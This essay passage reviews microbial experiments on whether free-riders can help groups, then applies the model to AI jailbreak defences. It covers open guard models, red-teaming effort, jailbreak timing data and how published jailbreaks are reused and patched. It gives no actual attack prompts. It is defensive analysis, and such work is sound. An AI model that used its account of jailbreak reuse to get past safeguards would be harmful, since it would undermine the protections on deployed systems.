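The lasting mix does slightly worse than full contribution. In all the games above that have a lasting mix, a contributor never does better than when everyone contributes, because it contributes the same amount and receives no more. Both types do equally well in a lasting mix, so the group's average can be no higher than under full contribution. A mixed group can have a higher average only when its free-riders are doing better than its contributors, and then the free-riders are spreading. Archetti and Scheuring are right that a lasting mix can come close to the best possible result,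 but its persistence is not evidence that the free-riders are helping.

A mix of contributors and free-riders can last and also outperform full contribution only if something else sustains it. In *Beneficial laggards*, Boza and Számadó (2010) found that competition between groups can do this. Their motivating example was lions, which may need four to seven hunters to surround large prey while other members of the pride hang back. In their simulations, groups of five hunted together and then fought other groups for territory. A group with a higher average payoff was more likely to win, and the winners replaced the losers entirely.

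Groups with too few hunters caught nothing, while those with too many caught their prey but wasted effort, which put them at a disadvantage in the fight. When only groups competed and each stayed in its own place, the number of hunters settled on average at exactly the number the hunt required. When individuals competed as well, mixed groups persisted unless the hunt needed all five members.

Boza and Számadó conclude that laggards contribute to the success of their group. Their evidence supports the over-provision claim, since the advantage comes from avoiding surplus hunting. It cannot show that having a laggard is better than having one fewer member, because every group has the same number of members. Without competition between groups, the lasting mix of contributors and laggards collapses once the burden of contributing passes a threshold, which is lower for larger groups.

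When Boza and Számadó made both hunting and territorial defence voluntary and costly in their model, some populations divided the labour over a narrow range of costs, with each individual contributing to only one task.

In an appendix, Morsky and Vural consider cells that share a linear benefit in small groups of N. A contributor gets back α/N of its own contribution and outgrows free-riders if α/N is greater than the cost, c. Morsky and Vural suggest that small tumours could favour contributors and large ones free-riders, so contributors might re-emerge whenever a large tumour seeded a small one. With the published values, however, N would have to be below 1.6, which rules out even a group of two. The cost would have to fall from 0.82 to below 0.65 for contributors to outgrow free-riders in pairs.

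### When free-riding helps against a common adversary

For free-riders to help in the way Morsky and Vural describe, six conditions have to hold:

1. The benefit saturates, so that the last contributors add less to the group than they cost it.
2. Contributing has a real cost, so that cutting back saves something.
3. There is strength in numbers. The enemy must be one that a larger or faster-growing group can exhaust or outrun.
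4. The group starts with enough contributors to supply the good.
5. The contest ends before free-riders take over, unless another force, such as competition between groups, keeps the contributors from disappearing.
6. The enemy gains nothing from the good.

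## Do living populations show the effect?

Microbiologists have tested parts of this account, but not all of it together. A full confirmation would show that groups mixing contributors and free-riders resist an adversary better than groups of contributors alone resist the same one. Mixed groups clearly did best in two studies, but one had no adversary and the other used a host plant whose defences played no known part in the result. When the harm came from an insect's body, a virus or a sudden loss of cells, free-riders generally weakened their groups.

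### Yeast that grow best with free-riders

The yeast enzyme invertase splits sucrose (table sugar) into glucose and fructose, which neighbouring cells can use. Cells grow better on these two sugars than on sucrose. In an experiment with no adversary, MacLean and colleagues compared ordinary contributors with free-riders that lacked the invertase gene but were otherwise identical. The free-riders could also take in whole sucrose and digest it internally, though slowly and inefficiently.

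Scarce glucose makes contributors produce invertase even when there is no sucrose to split. When both types grew together under these conditions, free-riders grew 4% faster because they didn't make the enzyme. When each type grew alone on sucrose, contributors benefited from the enzyme and grew about a fifth faster, at 0.56 doublings an hour compared with 0.46 for free-riders.

They then spread populations ranging from all free-riders to all contributors on plates of sucrose jelly, and counted the cells once the sugar had run out. The largest populations contained both types.

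To find out why, MacLean and colleagues built a model from the known chemistry of yeast and removed its features one at a time. The effect needed three of them. The first is that yeast produce fewer new cells from each unit of glucose when glucose is abundant. A plate full of contributors releases its glucose in a short, high spike, which the cells burn through quickly. Replacing some contributors with free-riders makes the spike lower and longer.

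The second feature is production that uses up contributors' resources and is poorly matched to need. Yeast adjust their invertase output to the surrounding glucose, not the remaining sucrose, so contributors keep making the enzyme after the sucrose is gone. When yeast in the model matched their output perfectly to the sucrose, the population grew largest with contributors alone. The third feature is spatial structure. On a plate, the glucose spike is highest around the contributors, whereas in a well-mixed liquid every cell meets the same concentration.

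Experiments supported two of these explanations. The advantage of mixed populations disappeared at a sucrose concentration of 0.01%, where glucose never becomes abundant enough to waste, and returned at 0.1%. The advantage also disappeared in well-shaken liquid. MacLean and colleagues had no easy way to test the mismatch between production and need, so that explanation rests on the model.

In yeast, unlike in the tumour model, extra contributors can reduce the benefit, because yeast waste more when more glucose is available at once. A contributor can therefore do better when some of its neighbours free-ride, which never happens in the volunteer and threshold games. This allows a lasting mix of contributors and free-riders to outperform full contribution. From their measurements, MacLean and colleagues estimated that the two types would settle at 38% contributors in better-mixed populations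 and 46% in more separated ones. Their model predicted that a population at that balance would outgrow one of only contributors, although a different share of contributors would do even better.

A second yeast study fits this explanation. In *Experimental evolution of yeast shows that public-goods upregulation can evolve despite challenges*, Lindsay, Holder and colleagues (2024) gave contributors an extra invertase gene that was always switched on. These cells grew faster than ordinary contributors in well-shaken sucrose. Ordinary contributors had therefore been making too little invertase for the fastest growth, so there was no over-production for free-riders to reduce. Over about 100 generations, contributors also evolved to make more invertase, even when they shared the culture with free-riders.

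### When one contributor is better than two

MacLean and colleagues also expressed their result as a condition on the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Clearing the road is worth b to each driver and takes c in effort. If both shovel, they split the work and each gets R = b − c/2. If only one shovels, that driver gets S = b − c and the other gets T = b. If neither shovels, both get nothing.

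Suppose drivers meet at random and a share p of them shovel. The average payoff is

p²R + p(1 − p)(S + T)

When everyone shovels, this average changes with p at a rate of 2R − (S + T). It is therefore higher with a few free-riders than with none if

S + T > 2R

In words, a contributor and a free-rider must together gain more than two contributors do.

The standard snowdrift game falls exactly on the boundary, since S + T and 2R both equal 2b − c. The average payoff therefore keeps rising until everyone shovels. Any waste that arises only when two contributors meet changes this result. If b is 4 and c is 2, two shovellers gain 3 each, or 6 in total, the same total as a shoveller paired with a free-rider. If two shovellers get in each other's way and lose 0.5 each, their total falls to 5. The average payoff then peaks at 2.57, when about 86% of drivers shovel, and is 2.5 when everyone does.

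In yeast, the wasted glucose and the surplus enzyme are losses of this kind. MacLean and colleagues treat the condition as a guide, not a description of their cultures, because the real costs and benefits change with the share of contributors and over time.

### Rice blast: free-riders in a living host

The fungus *Magnaporthe oryzae* causes rice blast, the most destructive disease of cultivated rice. It makes an enzyme, invertase, that lets it feed on the sucrose in the plant's leaves. In *Harbouring public good mutants within a pathogen population can increase both fitness and virulence* (2016), Lindsay, Kershaw and colleagues deleted the main invertase gene to create a free-riding strain. On its own, this strain produced far fewer spores and smaller lesions (patches of dead tissue) in rice leaves than the original strain did.

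The team placed drops containing about 1,000 spores on the leaves of young rice plants. Each drop held only contributors, only free-riders, or a mixture of the two. After nine days, enough for a full cycle of infection, they counted the new spores from 42 infections of each kind. They also measured lesions after seven days in 20 infections each of contributors, free-riders and a mixture of 80% contributors and 20% free-riders.

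The 80:20 mixture produced more spores and larger lesions than contributors alone, though the statistical evidence was stronger for the lesions. Every drop held the same number of spores, so the free-riders replaced contributors rather than adding to them. The result therefore supports the claim that a group can over-provide, but it does not show that having a free-rider is better than having nobody in its place.

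Lindsay and colleagues explain the result through two interacting social traits. One is making invertase, which provides a public good. The other is self-restraint, or using sugar slowly and efficiently, which leaves more food for the neighbours. When the team grew the fungus at different sugar concentrations, faster growth went with fewer spores per unit of sugar, as the yeast explanation would predict. A few free-riders lower the glucose around the contributors, so the population wastes less of it.

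Lindsay and colleagues tested this explanation without a plant. On plates with 1% sucrose, mixtures again produced more spores than contributors alone. The advantage disappeared at 0.01% sucrose, in shaken liquid, and on plates that supplied glucose directly, as it should if local spikes of glucose are the cause. They acknowledge that something else may also happen inside the leaf. For example, free-riders might use the energy they save to make other substances that damage the plant.

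The experiment shows that free-riders can make a fungal infection worse for the plant, but not that they do so by helping the fungus resist an attack. A living plant is closer to an adversary than a plate of sugar is, but the proposed mechanism concerns how the fungus uses the plant's sugar, and it also works on a plate, where nothing resists the fungus.

The advantage may also be temporary. In leaves where free-riders began at 20% of the population, they outgrew the contributors and reached roughly a third by the end of one cycle. The new spores contained both types, so the next infection could start with more free-riders than the last.

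### Breaking down an antibiotic

Bacteria that destroy an antibiotic come closest to a shared defence, because the public good acts directly on the adversary. Many resistant bacteria make a β-lactamase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin and related drugs. The enzyme protects the cell that makes it and lowers the dose its neighbours face. Sensitive bacteria, which don't make the enzyme, can free-ride on this protection.

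In *Bacterial cheating drives the population dynamics of cooperative antibiotic resistance plasmids*, Yurtsev, Chao and colleagues (2013) grew resistant and sensitive *Escherichia coli* together in the antibiotic ampicillin. Every 23 hours they diluted the culture 100-fold into fresh liquid with a new dose of ampicillin. The resistant cells carried the β-lactamase gene on a plasmid, a small loop of DNA separate from the chromosome. Carrying the plasmid slowed their growth, so without the antibiotic the sensitive cells grew 15% faster.

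Sensitive cells survived at 50 times the antibiotic dose that normally stops them growing. When resistant cells were common at the start, they removed the antibiotic quickly and the sensitive cells multiplied until the resistant share settled at about 25%. When a culture began below that share, it had so few resistant cells that the antibiotic lasted long enough to kill most of the sensitive ones, and the resistant share jumped to about 95% before falling back.

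The resistant cells persist because they keep most of the enzyme inside their outer membrane and so protect themselves first. Doubling the antibiotic dose roughly doubled the resistant share at which the culture settled, and doubling the starting density of cells roughly halved it. Sensitive cells do not remove the drug, so they could help the group recover only by multiplying faster once it has gone.

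Yurtsev and colleagues' model predicts that this contribution affects how fast a culture recovers. If too few cells are resistant, the antibiotic kills for too long, but if all of them are, every cell bears the burden of the plasmid. In the model, recovery is therefore fastest at a resistant share that is below 100% and different from the share at which the culture settles. This prediction is the result that most resembles the tumour model, but the team did not measure it. They did measure the density after 23 hours, which was about the same whatever the starting mix.

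The predicted advantage is also small. At the measured growth rates, a fully resistant culture needs about 4.2 hours of growth to recover from a 100-fold dilution, while a culture that grew at the sensitive cells' rate throughout would need about 3.6 hours. A mixture could therefore save little more than half an hour, and less if the antibiotic killed some of its sensitive cells first. In a 23-hour daily cycle, the fully resistant culture would catch up long before the next dose.

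Bacteria vary in how widely they share this defence. Randall and Griffin (2026), in *How social is social resistance?*, place β-lactamases on a continuum from almost private to highly cooperative. They argue that the public good is the removal of the antibiotic, not the enzyme itself. In *E. coli*, for instance, protection of neighbours rises with the enzyme's total activity, including activity inside the cell, because antibiotic that enters a resistant cell never returns to the surroundings.

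Small differences in biology can move an enzyme along this continuum. Some bacteria anchor their β-lactamase to a membrane. In species with a single membrane, this may keep the benefit close to the cell that made the enzyme. In species that also have an outer membrane, anchoring can spread the benefit, because the enzyme leaves the cell in small membrane bubbles and protects distant cells. The spacing of the cells and the number of gene copies in each cell also matter.

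The protection also occurs in patients. Randall and Griffin describe a throat infection in which resistant *Haemophilus influenzae* shielded a sensitive *Streptococcus* from treatment. Such cases show that free-riders benefit from a shared defence, but not that free-riders help the bacteria as a whole resist treatment.

A drug can also weaken the shared defence. When Yurtsev and colleagues added tazobactam, which blocks β-lactamase, the free-riding sensitive cells lost protection before the resistant cells that made the enzyme did. At a high enough dose of tazobactam, only resistant cells remained.

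### Infections and viruses that punish free-riding

Many animals withhold iron from infecting bacteria, so the siderophores that *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* cells share help them overcome one of their host's defences. Harrison, Browning and colleagues (2006), in *Cooperation and virulence in acute Pseudomonas aeruginosa infections*, injected waxmoth caterpillars with about 100 bacteria each. Thirty caterpillars received contributors, thirty received free-riders and thirty received an equal mix. Contributors killed their hosts in 12 hours on average, two hours sooner than free-riders, and the mixture took an intermediate time. In other caterpillars, contributors also grew the most over the first eight hours and free-riders the least.

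The growth of each type explains why the mixture did no better than contributors alone. Contributors grew more slowly beside free-riders than on their own, and the free-riders grew slightly more slowly still, so the mixture could not outgrow contributors alone. However, Harrison and colleagues measured deaths for only one mixture, with 50% free-riders. The rice fungus did better with 20% free-riders, and the experiment could have missed a similar benefit.

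Vasse, Torres-Barceló and Hochberg (2015), in *Phage selection for bacterial cheats leads to population decline*, used a phage as the adversary. A phage is a virus that infects bacteria, and this one kills the cells it infects by bursting them. They set up 140 populations of *P. aeruginosa*, with seven starting mixtures ranging from all contributors to all free-riders. Half had plenty of iron, and half had so little that they needed siderophores. Half of the populations in each iron condition also received the phage. Every day for five days, the team moved a tenth of each population into fresh liquid.

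Where iron was scarce and the phage was present, mixed populations grew well for the first 24 hours but were shrinking by the end of the experiment. Only the populations made up entirely of contributors were still growing by then. Where iron was plentiful, mixed and unmixed populations reached similar densities. Free-riders therefore harmed the group only where it needed the public good.

The phage also helped the free-riders spread. Contributors under attack made more of their main siderophore, about 19% more where iron was scarce, which probably increased their metabolic burden relative to free-riders. Contributors growing alone could recover because they evolved resistance. By the end, 98% of the colonies tested from these populations resisted the phage, compared with 18% of those from populations of free-riders. Vasse and colleagues suggest that in mixed populations, free-riders reduced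 the number of contributors so quickly that resistant contributors had little chance to arise.

Morgan, Quigley and colleagues (2012) found the reverse effect in *Selection on non-social traits limits the invasion of social cheats*, where phage slowed the spread of free-riding in a related species, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Resistance mutations are more likely to arise in the more numerous type, which was usually the contributors because most mixtures began with very few free-riders. The two studies used different bacteria, viruses and starting shares, so their results need not conflict. Morgan and colleagues tracked the share of free-riders but did not test whether mixed populations withstood the phage better. Unlike the immune system in the tumour model, a living adversary that its targets can evolve to resist may widen or narrow the gap between the two types' growth rates.

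Free-riding can also harm yeast populations when the threat is something other than an enemy. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations*, grew yeast on sucrose in liquid and diluted it 667-fold every day. In these normal conditions, free-riders did almost no harm. Mixed cultures settled at about 9% contributors but were only about 3% less dense than cultures of contributors alone.

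Sanchez and Gore then diluted the cultures 32,000-fold on a single day. This removed both types alike, as a common adversary would, although nothing living attacked the yeast. All six cultures of contributors alone recovered, and all six mixed cultures died out. Across a range of such shocks, contributors alone could withstand one about five times as severe as mixed cultures could. Yeast need enough contributors close together to build up a supply of glucose, and after the shock the unmixed cultures held about 1.9 contributors per microlitre, compared with about 0.15 in the mixed ones.

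The speed of the change also mattered. Only one of six mixed cultures survived when the daily dilution rose suddenly from 667-fold to 1,739-fold, but all six survived when it rose in two steps ten days apart. Contributors do better when they are rare, so a mixed population can rebuild its supply of the public good if conditions worsen slowly enough.

### Free-riders as a treatment

If free-riders weaken an infection, doctors might add them on purpose. Harrison and colleagues raised this possibility for long-lasting infections. Brown, West and colleagues (2009) developed it further in *Social evolution in micro-organisms and a Trojan horse approach to medical intervention strategies*. A free-riding strain would spread through the infection and leave it smaller and less harmful. The strain could also carry a useful weakness, such as sensitivity to an antibiotic. Once it had replaced most of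 the resistant bacteria, the antibiotic would work again.

Their model supports the idea, but it assumes a linear benefit, and under that assumption replacing contributors with free-riders never helps the group. In the model, the treatment can also fail if bacteria interact mainly with their own kind, because free-riders then get too little of the shared good to spread.

Mutlu, Vanderpool and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting cooperative pathogen behaviour for enhanced antibiotic potency*, tried the approach on wounds in mice. They added one antibiotic-sensitive free-rider for every ten resistant contributors, and by the seventh day free-riders made up as much as 75% of the bacteria. Antibiotics then reduced the number of bacteria in tissue taken from these wounds. Before that treatment, mixed and unmixed infections did not differ significantly in total bacteria (six mice per group), so the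 benefit came from the free-riders' sensitivity to the antibiotic. In a thicker laboratory medium, where cells and their products move less freely, the free-riders spread less and the antibiotic worked less well.

Such treatments could make a disease worse, as a less harmful strain did in the rice experiment. Lindsay and colleagues raise the same concern about cancer, where some researchers have proposed encouraging tumour cells that make no growth factors. Anyone using a treatment of this kind needs evidence that the infection or tumour is not already over-producing the good. If it is, the added free-riders could remove a burden from the population they are meant to weaken.

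### Which conditions explain the split?

| Experiment | What the population faced | Mixed groups compared with contributors alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast on plates, MacLean and colleagues | No adversary | Larger final population |
| Rice blast fungus, Lindsay and colleagues | A living rice plant | More spores and larger lesions with 20% free-riders |
| *E. coli*, Yurtsev and colleagues | An antibiotic | Similar final density; faster recovery predicted but not measured |
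| *P. aeruginosa*, Harrison and colleagues | A living caterpillar | Slower growth and later death of the host |
| *P. aeruginosa* with scarce iron, Vasse and colleagues | A virus | Growth at first, then decline |
| Yeast in liquid, Sanchez and Gore | A sudden loss of cells | Extinction after a shock that contributors alone survived |

The first of the six conditions best explains why free-riders helped some populations and not others. They helped where the last contributors took more from the group than they added. The yeast and rice studies provide good evidence for this, because the advantage of mixing contributors with free-riders vanished when the experimenters removed the waste and returned when they restored it. *Quorum-sensing and cheating in bacterial biofilms* reports the opposite situation in *P. aeruginosa*, where growth fell as the share of free-riders rose. Growth increased when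 the experimenters added a chemical signal that makes contributors produce more, so these contributors had been producing too little.

The burden of contributing also matters, but it is not enough by itself to make mixing contributors with free-riders beneficial. Resistant *E. coli* bore a larger measured burden than yeast contributors, yet only the yeast showed a measured gain from mixing. In the caterpillars, free-riders did not outgrow the contributors beside them, whatever they saved by not contributing.

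The worst failures happened because contributors were scarce or the contest was long. Vasse and colleagues' mixtures did well for a day but were declining within a week. Sanchez and Gore's yeast populations had so few contributors left that a single shock wiped them out. The experiments on yeast plates and rice leaves did not test either effect, because both ended after one round of growth.

The adversary gained nothing obvious from the public good in most of these experiments. The phage may be an exception. Vasse and colleagues suggest that it might cause bacteria to make more siderophores because the extra iron also helps the phage reproduce, but they did not test this.

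Strength in numbers has had the least testing. A phage multiplies inside the cells it attacks, so a larger population can feed it instead of exhausting it. Only resistant cells remove an antibiotic, so adding sensitive ones does not use it up any faster. In the tumour model, by contrast, every tumour cell helps wear down the immune system. A direct test would need an adversary that every member of the group helps wear down, and contributors that were already over-producing.

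## Who contributes to AI jailbreak defences, and who free-rides?

In the yeast experiments, a free-rider was a cell that lacked one gene. AI companies are harder to sort into contributors and free-riders, because most that publish jailbreak defences also use data, models or tools that other companies published.

### What developers have released

In October 2025, OpenAI released two guard models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, with about 117 billion and 21 billion weights. A deployer gives either model a policy in ordinary language and a piece of content to check against it. The model produces a written chain of reasoning and a verdict, and the deployer decides what to do with them. To change its policy, the deployer only has to edit the text, whereas it would have to retrain an older guard model, which learns from thousands of labelled examples and never receives the policy itself.

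OpenAI did not release everything it uses. *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a model already used in important products, but OpenAI calls it an open version of an approach developed for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. According to OpenAI's technical report, the open models had no extra training data on biology or cybersecurity, two fields where developers worry a lot about misuse. In March 2026, OpenAI added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, but *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) notes that they do not reflect the company's full internal policies.

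Meta offers Llama Guard 4, which checks text and images, and Llama Prompt Guard 2, which checks specifically for jailbreaks and similar attacks. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 has only 22 million weights. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues report that Meta also published the code of LlamaFirewall, a set of security checks it uses in its own products. Google's ShieldGemma 2, from 2025, checks images. Its weights are free to download, but users must first accept Google's licence, according to the *ShieldGemma 2 model card*.

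NVIDIA released a newer guard, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, in June 2026, and the French company Mistral released another, Shieldstral, in August. Both check text and images, and both accept a deployer's own policy. Ponak reports in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that the vast majority of open safety models released that year can accept custom policies.

Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord founded the non-profit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) in February 2025 to build and share such tools. It started with $28 million in funding. ROOST now lists models from Roblox, Mistral, the research institute Mila and the smaller companies Zentropi and Musubi, alongside its own software for reviewing content and enforcing rules. Much of this deals with harassment, fraud or child safety on online platforms, so the $28 million does not measure spending on jailbreak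 defences.

The free tools have improved. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* compares six text guards by F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a guard misses harmful content or flags harmless content. On one set of prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard scored 88.2, Shieldstral 88.1, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard 87.3, NVIDIA's new model 84.4, Llama Guard 4 74.3 and an older ShieldGemma model 46.0. Mistral published these scores to promote its own model, and the fixed cut-off it used for ShieldGemma may not suit that model. The test also used a fixed set of prompts, and sorting those is easier than resisting a person who keeps trying new ones.

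Anthropic published a method for training classifiers to block jailbreaks but did not release the weights. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, used a language model to generate examples of each, and trained two classifiers on the examples. One checks what the user types, and the other checks the main model's answer as it is produced and can stop it partway. The paper includes the full constitutions but omits some details of the method for security reasons.

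*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs less compute. A lightweight check screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. The lightweight check reuses calculations that the main model has already made, so copying it requires access to the main model's internal workings. A deployer that rents a closed model over the internet does not normally have that access, even though the method is public.

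| Defence | What others can have | What the developer keeps or restricts |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Weights, an outline of the method, some policies | Safety Reasoner and the full internal policies |
| LlamaFirewall (Meta) | Code | – |
| ShieldGemma 2 (Google) | Weights and a paper | Users must accept Google's licence |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (NVIDIA) | Weights and a summary of the training | Some internal training data |
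| Shieldstral (Mistral) | Weights and a detailed account of the method | Mistral's announcement covers only the weights |
| CoPE-B (Zentropi) | Weights of the text version | The version that handles images is for subscribers |
| Constitutional Classifiers (Anthropic) | Most of the method and the constitutions | Weights and some details of the method |

### What contributing costs

Preparing training data is a large part of the work. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) used about 54.1 million samples in *Shieldstral*. Some 45.2 million came from open text datasets with incompatible labels, so the team designed a separate conversion process for each dataset. They also used a language model to remove samples with doubtful labels. They generated another 4.4 million text samples and assembled 4.5 million with images. The paper names 11 core contributors. For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA also used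 human annotators and told them to skip very graphic images for their own protection.

Somebody then has to attack the defence to find its weaknesses, which developers call red-teaming. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack their defence and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all harmful requests in a field. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400 hours. Nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

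Finding weaknesses takes more testing as a defence improves. Cunningham and colleagues counted serious weaknesses in three versions of their system before the final one. In the oldest, testers found 13 in 695,000 queries, or one per 53,000. In the next two, they found two in 226,000 and five in 569,000, or about one per 113,000 in each. The counts are small, but they suggest that a weakness took about twice as much testing to find in the later two versions as in the oldest. Testers spent another 1,700 hours attacking the final version.

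Publishing a finished defence costs less than building it, but it still takes work. OpenAI worked with ROOST for months to find out what developers needed, test the models and write documentation. Publishing a defence may also give up a company's advantage over its rivals and, on some accounts, help attackers.

### What a free tool still costs

A deployer that downloads a guard still has to run it. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard fits on one H100, a powerful data-centre chip, while Shieldstral needs only a 16-gigabyte graphics card. gpt-oss-safeguard also takes more time and computing because it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, whereas Shieldstral gives its verdict in a single token, a small unit of text.

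OpenAI acknowledges that checking all of a platform's content this way is hard, so it uses smaller classifiers to choose what the reasoning model examines. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing in some of its recent launches. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a deployer with a difficult problem may have to build its own guard anyway.

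Anthropic's figures suggest that careful design can greatly reduce the computing a defence needs. Its 2025 system added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model. The first redesign by Cunningham and colleagues needed about 50% more than that system, but their final version needed less than a fortieth as much as the first redesign. This implies an overhead of around 1%, though the models differed between versions.

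Guards also refuse some harmless requests. The 2025 system refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic, and the final version flagged 0.05%. On a service with a million requests a day, those rates would mean 3,800 and 500 requests. Free guards can do much worse on some material. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 3% and 6% on three collections of images and questions presumed harmless. These rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic's classifiers look for a narrow range of weapons-related content and NVIDIA's look for many kinds of harm. A deployer whose users send requests like those in the third collection would still have to decide whether to accept blocking about one harmless request in 17.

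Deployers also have to handle upkeep. Mistral offers no hosted version of Shieldstral, so users have to maintain it themselves. Meta tells developers to move to Llama Prompt Guard 2, but each developer has to make the switch. Deployers also have to work on their policies. ROOST's testers found that Shieldstral did better with detailed policies than with short ones, and Ponak warns that when a deployer's rules differ from the judgements a guard learned in training, the guard may follow its training.

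These running costs do not cancel the free-rider's advantage, because a developer that uses its own guard has to pay them too.

### Does the spending buy robustness?

Evidence from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, suggests that safeguards do not improve automatically as AI models become more capable. If they did, there would be little to free-ride on. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) compared models' capability, measured by a science test, with their resistance to attack in a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

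Davies attributes most of the progress to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training. His team took about 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another that came out six months later. The best evidence for his explanation is a single model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The model's capability was the same in both cases, but companies had put more work into preventing biological misuse. Davies says that the time taken to jailbreak a model is a rough measure, and his team eventually jailbroke every model it tried.

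However, much of this investment stays private. Davies's figures show that effort improves a company's own safeguards, but not how much of that improvement another company gets by downloading a free guard.

### How many deployers use the free tools?

The closest thing to a measure of adoption is the number of downloads on Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. In August 2026, the page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* showed 5,595 monthly downloads, and in July, NVIDIA's page showed 7,444. One day after its release, Shieldstral had 166 downloads.

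These download numbers are a poor guide to use. A company might download a guard once and use it to protect millions of people, while a researcher might download it ten times without protecting anyone. Attackers can download it too. ROOST does have a usage figure for Osprey, its software for enforcing platform rules, which handles more than 50 million events a day at organisations such as the social network Bluesky. But Osprey deals with online abuse in general, so that figure is not a count of blocked jailbreaks.

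There is no public count of how many deployers run open guard models, or how many of those have published a defence themselves. The share of contributors, which is the starting point for the tumour model, is therefore unknown.

### Why firms contribute anyway

Many contributors needed the defence themselves. Mistral built Shieldstral to screen its own training data and to moderate its product Vibe. OpenAI developed its approach for internal use, and Meta runs LlamaFirewall in its own systems. Resistant bacteria similarly make an enzyme that protects them first and their neighbours second. Once a company has paid for a defence it needs, sharing it may cost little more.

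Competition gives some companies another reason to contribute. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools*, reports suspicions that OpenAI wanted to weaken Anthropic's advantage among businesses, where its models had a reputation for stronger safeguards. A market report from July 2025 had put Anthropic's share of business use at 32% and OpenAI's at 25%. Giving away a customisable guard made strong safeguards, one of Anthropic's selling points, easier to get elsewhere. This is an outside interpretation, and when Nolan asked OpenAI, its representatives only referred her to its published post and technical report.

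Releasing a defence is also good advertising. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told Nolan that a release signals that a company is giving something to the community. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) promotes the platform the company used to build the model and ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs. NVIDIA designs its models to run on its own chips, so it can gain from a guard model without charging licence fees.

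Outsiders may also improve the tool. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard as a preview to get feedback, and Pierre Stock of Mistral said a guardrail "only gets better when the community can push on it". A deployer that reports a fault or shares a well-written policy contributes to the defence, so it is not purely a free-rider.

Companies may also have a political motive for releasing defences. In July 2026 NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Good free safety tools make that easier to argue. Mistral, a founding member, released Shieldstral about a week after the launch. By the time of the Axios report, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI had signed an industry letter supporting open-weight AI, but Anthropic had not.

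These motives can change. Meta was an early and major source of open guards, but *Life After Llama* describes its move to closed weights in 2026 for its new leading model, Muse Spark. The guards Meta has already released remain available, but a company less interested in open models may have less reason to keep improving them.

### Two ways to assign the roles

The comparison with biology can run in either direction, because attackers share things too.

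| Role in the tumour model | Deployers as the population | Attackers as the population |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | Published defences | Published jailbreaks |
| Contributors | Organisations that pay to build defences and publish them | People who find jailbreaks and publish them |
| Free-riders | Deployers that use these defences and publish none | People who reuse these jailbreaks and publish none |
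| Common adversary | Attackers | Safeguards and the people who repair them |

If the population is developers and deployers, a small firm that runs Shieldstral and publishes nothing is a free-rider. Mavroudis said OpenAI's release is probably useful to small businesses that could not train such a model themselves.

The developers are harder to classify, because NVIDIA and Mistral each use the other's work and publish some of their own. NVIDIA built Nemotron 3.5 on a Google model and generated some of its training data with models from Alibaba, Google and Mistral. About 84% of the training samples for Mistral's Shieldstral came from open text datasets, and Mistral chose the final version partly by its score on a dataset that NVIDIA had published. The two companies are therefore more like the tumour model's "mixed type", whose cells all make a moderate amount of the good, than like pure contributors.

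Anthropic contributes a method that others can copy but no weights that they can run. The tumour model has no cell equivalent to a company that builds a strong safeguard, publishes nothing about it and uses nobody else's work. Such a company pays the full cost of its safeguard without adding to the public good, but it isn't a free-rider.

If the attackers are treated as the population, contributing and free-riding differ more in the effort they take. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers found four universal jailbreaks for the oldest system, after an average of 27 hours, and one for the next version, after 100 hours. Reusing a jailbreak takes far less time. Davies's team broke a model in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public.

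The safeguards then correspond to the immune system. They block anyone who uses a known jailbreak, whether or not that person discovered it, just as effector cells kill contributors and free-riders at the same rate.

### Why heavy use can ruin a jailbreak

Each use of a jailbreak gives the defender a chance to notice it and fix the weakness, so a jailbreak that many people share may stop working for all of them, including the person who found it. This makes it more like a common pasture, which too many animals can ruin, than like the growth substance, which does not become less effective when a tumour cell uses it.

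Defenders also use the attackers' public good, published jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues had a language model generate new attacks from descriptions of known techniques, and used those attacks as training data. Meta trained Llama Prompt Guard 2 on a large collection of known attacks, and an NVIDIA safety dataset of more than 386,000 samples includes jailbreaks. A published jailbreak can therefore strengthen guards at companies it was never used against.

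In the tumour model, each extra cell attracts effector cells but also disables some of them. Using a jailbreak clearly attracts defenders in a similar way, but it is less clear that it disables any of them. A flood of attempts could perhaps overload the people who review them. Without some effect of that kind, extra free-riders only lead to an earlier repair, provided somebody makes one. Some new models are vulnerable to very common jailbreaks, and nobody can force a repair on a copy of an open model that an attacker has already downloaded.

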